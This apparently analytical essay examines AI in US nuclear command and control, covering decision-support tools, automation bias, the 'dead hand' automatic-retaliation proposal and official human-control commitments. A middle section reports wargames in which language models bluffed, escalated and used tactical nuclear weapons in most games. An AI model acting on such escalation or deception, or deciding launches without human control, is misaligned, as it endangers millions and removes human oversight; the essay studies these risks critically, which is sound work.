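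Air Force and Space Force officers expressed similar hopes at a 2025 symposium. They thought AI could speed up decisions, help orders get through, and assist with intelligence, maintenance and logistics, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Maintenance has advanced furthest in public, but the Air Force's maintenance notice for Minuteman was only a request for information.

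### Four tasks at headquarters

STRATCOM has not published designs for its decision-support tools, so the table is a reconstruction of how AI might do four of the tasks that officials and analysts mention.

| Task | Input | Output | Who would check it | Does old equipment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Agency reports, images and intercepted signals | A short summary with links to the originals | Intelligence analysts | No, because most reports are already digital |
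| Tracking force status | Readiness reports from missile, submarine and bomber units | A current list of available weapons | Staff officers and the units themselves | Partly, because old message formats need converting |
| Revising strike plans | Targets, available weapons, ranges and timings | A new assignment of weapons to targets | Planners, lawyers and a separate checking program | No, because planners already use computers |
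| Preparing options for the president | The warning assessment, existing plans and force status | A few options with their likely consequences | STRATCOM's commander and the president's other advisers | Not directly, but it needs good data from the other tasks |

A language model could read several hundred intelligence reports overnight and pick out the important ones. An analyst can check what the summary includes by opening the original reports, but cannot easily notice what the model left out. Suppose 400 reports arrive, five of them important, and the model has a 5 percent chance of missing each important one. If those errors are independent, it has about a 23 percent chance of missing at least one. If the model selects 20 reports and the analyst reads another 20 at random from the remaining 380, the analyst has only about a 5 percent chance of finding any particular report that the model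 missed.

STRATCOM could start by running such a tool alongside its present process. Analysts would keep writing their own summaries for some months, then compare them with the tool's. Hays rates this kind of sorting as a medium risk because it shapes how leaders see events.

Most of the benefit in tracking force status comes from digital conversion. If staff retype 400 missile reports a day and make a mistake in one of every 200, two entries are wrong each day. An automatic link would remove those errors with a few lines of ordinary code and no machine learning. A language model might help to read free-text remarks in old message formats, but only until the services replace those formats.

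Hays puts routine monitoring of forces in the low-risk group. Monitoring them after a nuclear attack would be much harder, because a unit might be silent for several reasons. If an attack destroyed 50 of 100 command posts and cut off another 15 that still worked, software that treated silence as destruction would count those 15 as destroyed, or 30 percent of the survivors. Hays suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to make better estimates. As with missile warning, developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, so officers would need to see the estimate as a range and know which posts had reported.

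Planners have to reassign weapons in a strike plan if a submarine is in port or a target moves. Ten weapons can be matched with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, too many to try by hand. But conventional software can find the best match without trying them all, using methods mathematicians developed in the 1950s, and it can apply fixed rules about range and timing. Another program can then check that the plan follows the rules. A machine-learning model would add little to this work and would make it harder to check.

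Machine learning has more to offer in finding targets, especially missiles on trucks, but it introduces uncertainty that may not be visible in a finished plan. If a plan depends on five identifications, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, in which a new detection leads to new priorities. This is efficient when the detection is correct, but if it is wrong, the revised target list can look like further evidence of an attack even though it repeats the original mistake.

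A tool could help prepare options for the president by comparing existing plans with the current state of the forces, dropping the options that are no longer possible, and drafting a short description of the rest. It could be used with an old voice-conferencing system, because an officer could read its text aloud. The president's advisers would have only minutes to check the text. Hays rates crisis decision support as high risk if people under time pressure treat a recommendation as authoritative.

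How a tool presents its output matters as much as its accuracy. If it presents three strikes and recommends one, leaders may not see waiting or telephoning the other government as options. Hays therefore suggests that displays show the trade-offs in several scenarios, including diplomatic ones, rather than a single proposal for leaders to accept or reject.

### How people treat a machine's advice

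All four tasks depend on people catching the software's mistakes, and experiments suggest that people often miss them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without one responded to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

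A 2000 experiment found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss what an automated aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias reduced the second error but not the first. NC3 relies heavily on having two people confirm an action. This protects well against a rogue officer, but it may protect much less well against a convincing mistake on a screen that both officers are reading.

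Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task. Participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

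This should worry an organisation that is introducing millions of people to AI through short courses and a general chatbot. But the researchers measured what people already knew about AI rather than assigning them to training, so the study doesn't show that a short course causes overconfidence. The participants were also members of the public answering an online survey, whereas nuclear officers have far more training and more reason to be careful. In a crisis, though, officers would also be tired, frightened and short of time.

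Analysts often cite the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 in this discussion. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, fired on the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Hays uses the case to warn that automation can shorten the time people have to think.

It fits that warning only in part. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The crew would have had better information if they had trusted the computer more. However, the display made the change in altitude hard to notice, which is a lesson for anyone designing a screen for NORAD or STRATCOM.

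A better example of automation bias comes from the Iraq war of 2003, when a US Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew could have stopped the launch, but they had about a minute to decide and little information besides the classification. They accepted it and fired, killing both airmen.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

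Researchers have also tested how language models behave in a crisis. In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose both a public signal and an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

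At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. All-out attacks on cities and strategic forces were rare. The models bluffed, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

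The 95 percent figure comes from a small sample of 21 games. If 20 of 21 independent games went nuclear, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to almost 100 percent. The games also shared the same three models and rules, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate crises would. Payne had no human players in the same scenarios for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the game.

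*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also depended on which model was used and on whether the researchers asked directly for a decision or first had the model simulate a discussion among several players.

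In a 2025 study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly by giving seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also tended to recommend milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A planner who used such a model to predict an opponent's next move might therefore expect too much restraint.

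The simulations cannot show how likely a real tool at STRATCOM would be to lead a president towards nuclear war. Such a tool would advise rather than play to win. It might only retrieve plans and state facts about them, and engineers could stop it from recommending anything. Its developers would also train and test it for the job, while the researchers used general commercial models with little adjustment. All of those models already have successors, which could behave better or worse.

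They show that small changes in wording or timing can change a model's advice. This matters because the tool's users will be under a severe deadline. STRATCOM could test for this by giving a model the same facts in a different order and with different time limits, then checking whether the options it suggests change.

The simulations also leave out the person receiving the advice, who is the main safeguard in every official plan. A more useful experiment would have qualified officers judge realistic cases, some with the tool and some without, and would plant errors in the tool's output. Researchers would need about 200 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 10 to 20 percent. That is feasible even if only a small fraction of the 41,000 people in the command's component forces are planners, because each officer could judge several cases.

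### The case for more help from machines

Supporters usually begin by arguing that AI would give the president more time to decide. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, detecting and assessing it takes 8, preparing the options takes staff 7, and sending an order takes 5. The president has 10 minutes left. If software cut the preparation to 2 minutes, the president would have 15. But if a submarine-launched missile would land in 15 minutes, the president would have no time left even with the faster preparation.

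The president might not get those extra minutes, because staff might use them to ask for another round of analysis or to add more options, which the software makes easy to produce. The deadline applies mainly to weapons that an attack could destroy on the ground. The president can wait and still retaliate with submarines, but a tool that displays only a countdown could make this easy to forget.

The argument about clerical errors is stronger. Staff who copy numbers between systems will sometimes make mistakes, and Cotton's wish to end that work is sensible. As the force-status example suggests, better data links would solve much of the problem. AI can also help by catching inconsistencies, such as a submarine listed at sea in one report and in dry dock in another. A false alarm does little harm here, because an officer can resolve the conflict with a telephone call.

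*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) adds that AI could improve how people verify and present warning information, as well as how they process it. A tool that shows which sensors agree, which are silent and how often similar signals have been false could slow hasty judgements. It would still need sensor data that had not all passed through one classifier.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. This division is reasonable, and peacetime is the best time to start, because an officer in a training game can treat a model's strange prediction as an idea to discuss, while during an attack it might be one of only a few things the president hears.

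Officials also cite competition. Correll said that the first country to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". That may be true in conventional war, where the side that acts first can win a battle. The advantage is less clear in nuclear planning, because a country that can already retaliate after absorbing an attack does not necessarily become safer by producing its war plan faster.

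### The objections, and resilience over speed

Advice from a machine-learning model can be hard to explain. If an officer asks why an option ranks first, the model can produce a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what determined the ranking. Hays wants transparent steps and independent auditors, but admits that models get harder to explain as they become more capable. Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by using the model to find information and ordinary software to do the calculations. The officer can then trace a weapon's range or arrival time to its source. A prediction of how a foreign leader will react cannot be checked this way.

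Staffs that share a tool can also share its errors, as can sensors that share a classifier. If three staffs rely on one summary and it omits a sign that an alarm is false, all three may miss that sign. Cotton's call for common, trusted data makes sense for facts such as the number of missiles ready to launch, but less so for interpretations, where disagreement between two independent teams may be a useful warning to the president.

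The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that AI may become good enough at finding missiles that leaders are tempted to destroy or sabotage them on the ground before any launch, an approach the military calls "left of launch". Keeping a human in the loop does not remove this temptation, since a human would order the strike. Better intelligence could also calm a crisis by showing that no launch is under way. But an opponent who feared losing its missiles might disperse them or prepare to fire, producing the activity the software is meant to detect.

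Correll has warned that opponents' AI could "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. If the United States responded by making its own decisions faster too, each side would have more reason to fear the other's speed and less time to find out whether a warning was false.

Hays argues for putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. A system should keep working, perhaps less well, after it loses some parts or an enemy feeds it false data. Faster analysis is dangerous if it leads people to skip checking a second sensor or gives them too little time to think. Hays also points out that the coded locks on nuclear weapons are designed to slow their use.

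Hays rejects the idea that planners must choose between speed and resilience. Quickly finding out which command posts survived an attack, for example, would make the whole system more resilient. But the benefit depends on which step gets faster. Cotton's promise to "accelerate human decision-making" could mean shortening the paperwork before a decision or the decision itself, and only the first clearly helps.

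Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier view that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. An important risk with planning tools is that staff who have used one every day for five years may no longer be able to prepare options by hand when it fails. STRATCOM could preserve that skill by switching the tool off without warning partway through some exercises and having it produce wrong outputs in others.

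## The 2019 proposal for automatic retaliation and the rules on human control

STRATCOM's public plans use AI to help people decide. In an August 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that this might not be enough, and that the United States might need software that could choose a nuclear response and order it. No one else has taken the argument that ageing NC3 systems need AI as far. The US government has since made several commitments to keep people in the process, but most summaries overstate what those commitments cover.

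### The argument from shrinking time

Lowther and McGiffin began with the system's Cold War designers, who expected Soviet missiles to come from deep inside Soviet territory, which would give American leaders time to react. In the 1950s, bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes from land and 15 from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin expected newer hypersonic missiles and stealthy, low-flying cruise missiles to cut it further, a trend they called "attack-time compression".

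"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019) warned that the president might soon be unable to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order before the missiles arrived. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. A system certain to retaliate would remove that temptation, so it could be valuable even if nobody wanted it to fire.

The authors weighed three other ways out:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded.
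- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. The authors called this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
- It could put the enemy under the same time pressure by placing missiles near its borders, in the hope that shared danger would lead to a treaty.

The 2019 proposal listed AI as the fourth option, with no clear preference for it. It said AI might ease the problem only "to a small degree", and that the choice among the options was "not our primary concern".

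The age of the systems matters less to this argument than its opening suggests. The authors blamed the problem on new Russian and Chinese weapons and thought the Pentagon's modernisation plans would not solve it. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, repeated that replacing the components might not save enough time, and called for a complete redesign. If that is right, a system with all new parts would need AI as much as the present one.

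### What the software would do

At present the president decides how to respond after receiving warning of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin would have the president approve responses to various kinds of attack in advance. When the sensors reported an attack, the software would assess it, choose a response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out, without needing a further human decision.

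The phrase "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system, Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Lowther and McGiffin cite a description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, writes that if Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and received nothing from Moscow, it would notify launch officers, who then had authority to fire. A later article in War on the Rocks also describes the system passing authority to an official, so a person still took the last step in both of these accounts.

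"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" acknowledged that its proposed system would go further than Perimeter by determining what kind of attack was coming and selecting the response. Perimeter was a switch that responded to the loss of the leadership.

The 2019 proposal also acknowledged that the system would be hard to train. The program that mastered the board game Go learned from repeated play, and no system can learn nuclear war that way. According to the proposal, narrow software that only detected an attack and matched it to a planned option would be easier to build than a system that kept learning.

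### Where the minutes go

The government does not publish how long each step from warning to launch takes. Hays describes the order of the steps and gives a total warning time of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack. The times in the table are hypothetical. The land-based case uses the same figures as the earlier example, in which the president had 10 minutes to decide. In the submarine case, the missile lands after 14 minutes and the staff hurry.

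| Step | Land-based missile: now | With faster software | Submarine missile: now | With faster software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Assessment | 6 min | 4 min | 3 min | 2 min |
| Conference and briefing | 7 min | 2 min | 3 min | 2 min |
| Transmission and launch | 5 min | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Left for the decision | 10 min | 18 min | 1 min | 4 min |

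Detection is already automatic, but it cannot start until the rocket has climbed high enough for a satellite to pick up its heat, and better software would not shorten that delay.

During the assessment, software could combine the sensor reports sooner. But if commanders want a radar to confirm what the satellites have detected, they have to wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon. Even at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, a missile is visible only to radars within about 3,700 kilometres.

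Software could save the most time in the conference call, by preparing the options while officials are still joining. It could not wake the president or get the president to a secure telephone, so two minutes is optimistic.

Automating the transmission of launch orders would save little time. Computers can format an order almost instantly, but crews must then authenticate it and act together. These steps are deliberately slow because they provide negative control, which prevents unauthorised or accidental launch.

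On these figures, faster software would help a good deal against a land-based missile and somewhat against one from a submarine, and in both cases the president could still decide. But if the missile took only six minutes to arrive, the shortest time in Lowther and McGiffin's article, detection and transmission would take all six, and no improvement in the conference could help. Only a decision made in advance would be fast enough, which is the strongest point in favour of their proposal.

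The 2019 proposal uses the figure of six minutes in two ways. It first quotes Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who gives six minutes as the possible flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile. It later uses six minutes as the most time a president may have to decide. According to the proposal, America's adversaries were still developing these missiles.

Distance is a further problem. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 340 miles in six minutes, so one fired from off the Atlantic coast could reach Washington in that time. STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska is some 800 miles from the nearest sea, a flight of about 14 minutes, and the Minuteman silos are also beyond the six-minute range. A missile arriving within six minutes would therefore threaten the president more than the weapons.

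O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, examined the other new weapons and found little change in the danger. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket and then glides through the atmosphere. Over long distances it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach the US Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles have already threatened Washington for decades.

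Glide vehicles fly low, perhaps 50 kilometres up, so a ground radar can detect them from only about 800 kilometres away. Satellites might detect a launch many minutes before any radar could confirm it. Leaders would have a longer warning, but for more of that time they would rely on one kind of sensor. That is a good reason to improve tracking but a poor reason to launch without asking the president, because the evidence would be weaker than usual.

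### What the president can postpone

The president has to decide before incoming missiles land only if they would destroy the means to respond. Bombers can take off on a warning and come back if it proves false. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The main loss from waiting would be the 400 missiles in silos, so the tightest deadline applies to weapons that nobody can recall or disable after launch.

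Mobile missiles, as in Lowther and McGiffin's first alternative, would relax that deadline. The Air Force has instead decided to build 450 new silos for Sentinel, so presidents will face the same pressure for as long as it is in service.

Under official policy, the United States does not have to retaliate immediately. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the country can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, and that its forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes that statement but objects that the forces are still arranged in a way that could give a president ten minutes to decide. Hays adds that the government is deliberately unclear about whether it would respond on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack.

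The best answer to the argument from submarines is that submarines need an order to launch. If an attack killed the president and cut communications, the surviving submarines might never receive one, and an enemy might gamble on that. This serious concern supports buying new relay aircraft and planning carefully for who succeeds the president.

O'Brien listed cheaper remedies than an automatic system: more mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, the ability to refuel the next Air Force One in flight, and a "letter of last resort". None of these needs machine learning. British prime ministers write letters of last resort to their submarine captains, with instructions in case all communication is lost. Hays has found no public evidence that American submarines carry them. A letter would weaken negative control, because a captain would have to judge whether the government still existed,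 but the captain could spend days listening for signals before acting.

AI could also undermine this reasoning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that if an adversary could use AI to locate submerged submarines reliably, a country might lose confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. The pressure to decide early would then be much greater.

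### The replies

Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the "dead hand" article appeared. At a conference the next month, he said he had read it and his immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He described himself as the Pentagon's strongest supporter of AI, but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

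Shanahan's refusal was more a personal judgement than a ruling, because his centre had no part in modernising NC3. He argued that the technology was immature and that the use of nuclear weapons was "the ultimate human decision". The first objection is weaker because the technology may mature, while the second does not depend on how good the software is. Lowther replied in October that the limits of AI might be gone in one, five or ten years, and AI has improved enormously since then.

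Klare's critique focused more on gradual change than on automatic launch. He accepted that the Pentagon was planning nothing like the computers in *WarGames* or *The Terminator*. He expected people to keep the final authority while machines increasingly assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the possible responses. He also pointed out that the Pentagon meant to link NC3 with its network for conventional war, so data from a conventional battle could raise a machine's estimate of the nuclear threat.

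Klare argued that machines are poor at judging context. If an enemy suddenly moves troops, an analyst who follows politics may recognise a routine rotation, while software may classify the move as preparation for an attack. His example of human judgement was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly told his superiors that a warning of American missiles was a computer error. Klare overstated the difference when he wrote that machines cannot feel such doubts, because software can report low confidence. But its developers have to anticipate the grounds for doubt, and somebody has to be free to act on them.

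Klare also described a possible "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs can cause:

1. One country's software misreads a movement by the other as preparation for an attack.
2. It orders its own side to prepare a response.
3. The other country's software detects those preparations and orders its side to do the same.
4. Each round seems to confirm the original mistake, until one side fires.

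Such a loop requires both sides to link assessment to action automatically. If people in either country have to approve each step, they have a chance to break the loop, though they might still fail if they trust the same mistaken assessment.

Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He granted that AI would make mistakes but said that people do too, and that layers of protection, rather than perfect individuals, had prevented disaster. He argued that such layers would also guard against AI's mistakes. This is a reasonable standard, but during past false alarms the layers included officers who could question the computers and check the sensors, and an automatic system would remove some of those layers.

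Reiner and Wehsener disliked both the proposal and the flat refusals. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), they argued that the Pentagon had to catch up with commercial technology. Lowther and McGiffin later quoted them as wanting a technical debate about the benefits and drawbacks instead of replies such as "just don't". Philip Reiner also co-wrote the 2025 primer that calls NC3 modernisation an opportunity to add AI.

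### The revised proposal of 2024

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gave a more detailed design. In peacetime, a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes.

In manual mode, AI would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy, hoping to frighten it into restraint.

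Manual mode is much easier to defend. The proposal rightly criticises presidents' absence from nuclear exercises, which means they might face the decision without ever having practised it. But neither practising nor recording the president's choices in advance requires AI, and a printed list of those choices would preserve most of the benefit.

To prevent errors, the authors would give each task to several algorithms of different design and have a person step in if the algorithms disagreed. This would catch mistakes that only one algorithm made, but it would also interrupt the response to some real attacks. If three algorithms each recognised 95 percent of attacks and made their errors independently, all three would recognise only about 86 percent of attacks. In the other 14 percent, a person would have to intervene within the few minutes that the authors consider too short for a person.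 If all three algorithms received the same false data, they might well agree on the wrong answer.

The automatic mode would also be most likely to operate during a crisis, when enemy forces are moving in unusual ways and enemy hackers may be feeding false data to the sensors. O'Brien had raised this problem in 2019. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but commanders in a war would be losing satellites and communications links and could not be sure that their remaining information was accurate.

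The 2019 proposal says its design does not give AI the authority to decide, which is true of manual mode. In automatic mode, the president chooses the responses in advance, but the software decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it resembles, and those are the decisions that would start a nuclear war.

### What the official texts require

The 2022 review contains the broadest American commitment to human control. Under it, the United States will in every case keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and firing the weapons. Automatic mode would break this commitment because the software would authorise the response alone.

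The review is a policy document, which a later president can replace. STRATCOM kept to the review's wording after Donald Trump returned to office, and General Cotton repeated it in his March 2025 testimony.

When Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control, as recorded in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement covers the decision but does not mention the warning that informs it or the order that follows. Shanahan describes the statement as nonbinding.

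The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law in December 2024. It states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" and the validation of messages from command authorities. The section sets no penalty for breaking this policy.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section keeps final authorisation under human control. The text more narrowly requires human actions in carrying out a decision, and seems to assume that the president will have made one. If software matched an attack to a response the president had chosen two years earlier and sent out the order, and missile crews then turned their keys, a lawyer could argue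 that the president had decided and that people had carried out the decision. The 2022 review would rule this out more clearly than the law does.

The U.S. Congress' *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, introduced in the current Senate, would add an outright ban. According to a summary, the Pentagon could not use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill also urges the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively. The ban would stop software from firing a missile but would not clearly stop it from ordering a crew to fire one.

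In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI (reported by Udinmwen, 2026, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons but is less precise, and neither government has explained how it will work.

| Text | Status | Human role it protects | Does it rule out the automatic mode? |
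|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably, unless a choice made in advance counts as the decision |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Statement of policy in law | Execution of the president's decisions | Not clearly, if crews still turn the keys |
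| Senate bill | Proposed | Launch and detonation | Not clearly, for the same reason |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Political agreement | Major military decisions | Probably, but the terms are vague |

Governments have also avoided firmer wording. Shanahan reports that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on the responsible military use of AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, much like the one in the 2022 review. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made the same promise in a United Nations paper in 2022, but that paper does not mention AI.

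### Uses of AI that remain open

All these texts allow machine learning in warning and advice, and Congress encourages it. Section 1638 says AI could strengthen the security of warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help scientists model the weapons. It also calls for care to ensure that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

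Agahi writes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, and looking for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

The 2022 review would require a person to be involved wherever such software was "critical to informing" the president, but it does not define "critical" or say what the person must be able to see or do. The filters on the new low-orbit satellites, for example, send down only the tracks of possible missiles. An officer on the ground can question those tracks, but if a filter discarded a real missile, the officer would have no track to question and could not correct the mistake, despite being in the loop.

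If software ranks four options and the president picks one, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the rules on human control. The rules do not require anyone to tell the president that a fifth option existed, or that a model wrote the summary of the enemy's intentions. These omissions could affect the decision because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

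### What critics would add

Shanahan's later article deals mostly with this gap. He considers automatic launch a well-understood danger that is relatively easy to prohibit, though he thinks formal international agreements against it are unlikely soon. He worries more about AI outside NC3 whose output reaches nuclear planners. At a minimum, he would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, such as chatbots, in assessments that support nuclear options. He would also set explicit limits on AI agents. The military would trace how AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems could influence a nuclear decision, and test those routes with teams that try to make them fail. If the combined effect proved too dangerous, he would have the military prohibit some uses.

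Disclosure is the most practical of these ideas, because an agency can label a document while writing it. But every office that later summarised the document would have to keep the label, and the president would learn from it only that AI had played a part, not whether the result was wrong.

Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about opportunities for adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan may have meant only the systems used to decide on and carry out a launch. If officials and critics use "NC3" for different parts of the system, they can accept the same rule but disagree about what it covers.

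Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. Agahi warns about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. People presumably approved that strike, so a rule requiring only human involvement would not have prevented it. Klare wanted Congress to question proposed uses of AI before the military adopts them, and the nuclear powers to consult one another about the risks.

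The prospects for consultation are mixed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements, and that they should take account of what Beijing might accept. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), AI was among the subjects planned for Xi's September visit to the White House.

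Verification would be difficult because inspectors can count silos but could not easily tell whether a command system was in manual or automatic mode, and its owner could change the setting after they left. An agreement about communication would depend less on inspection. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that US and Chinese experts want their governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Leaders might then have only minutes to work out whether the other government had ordered an attack.
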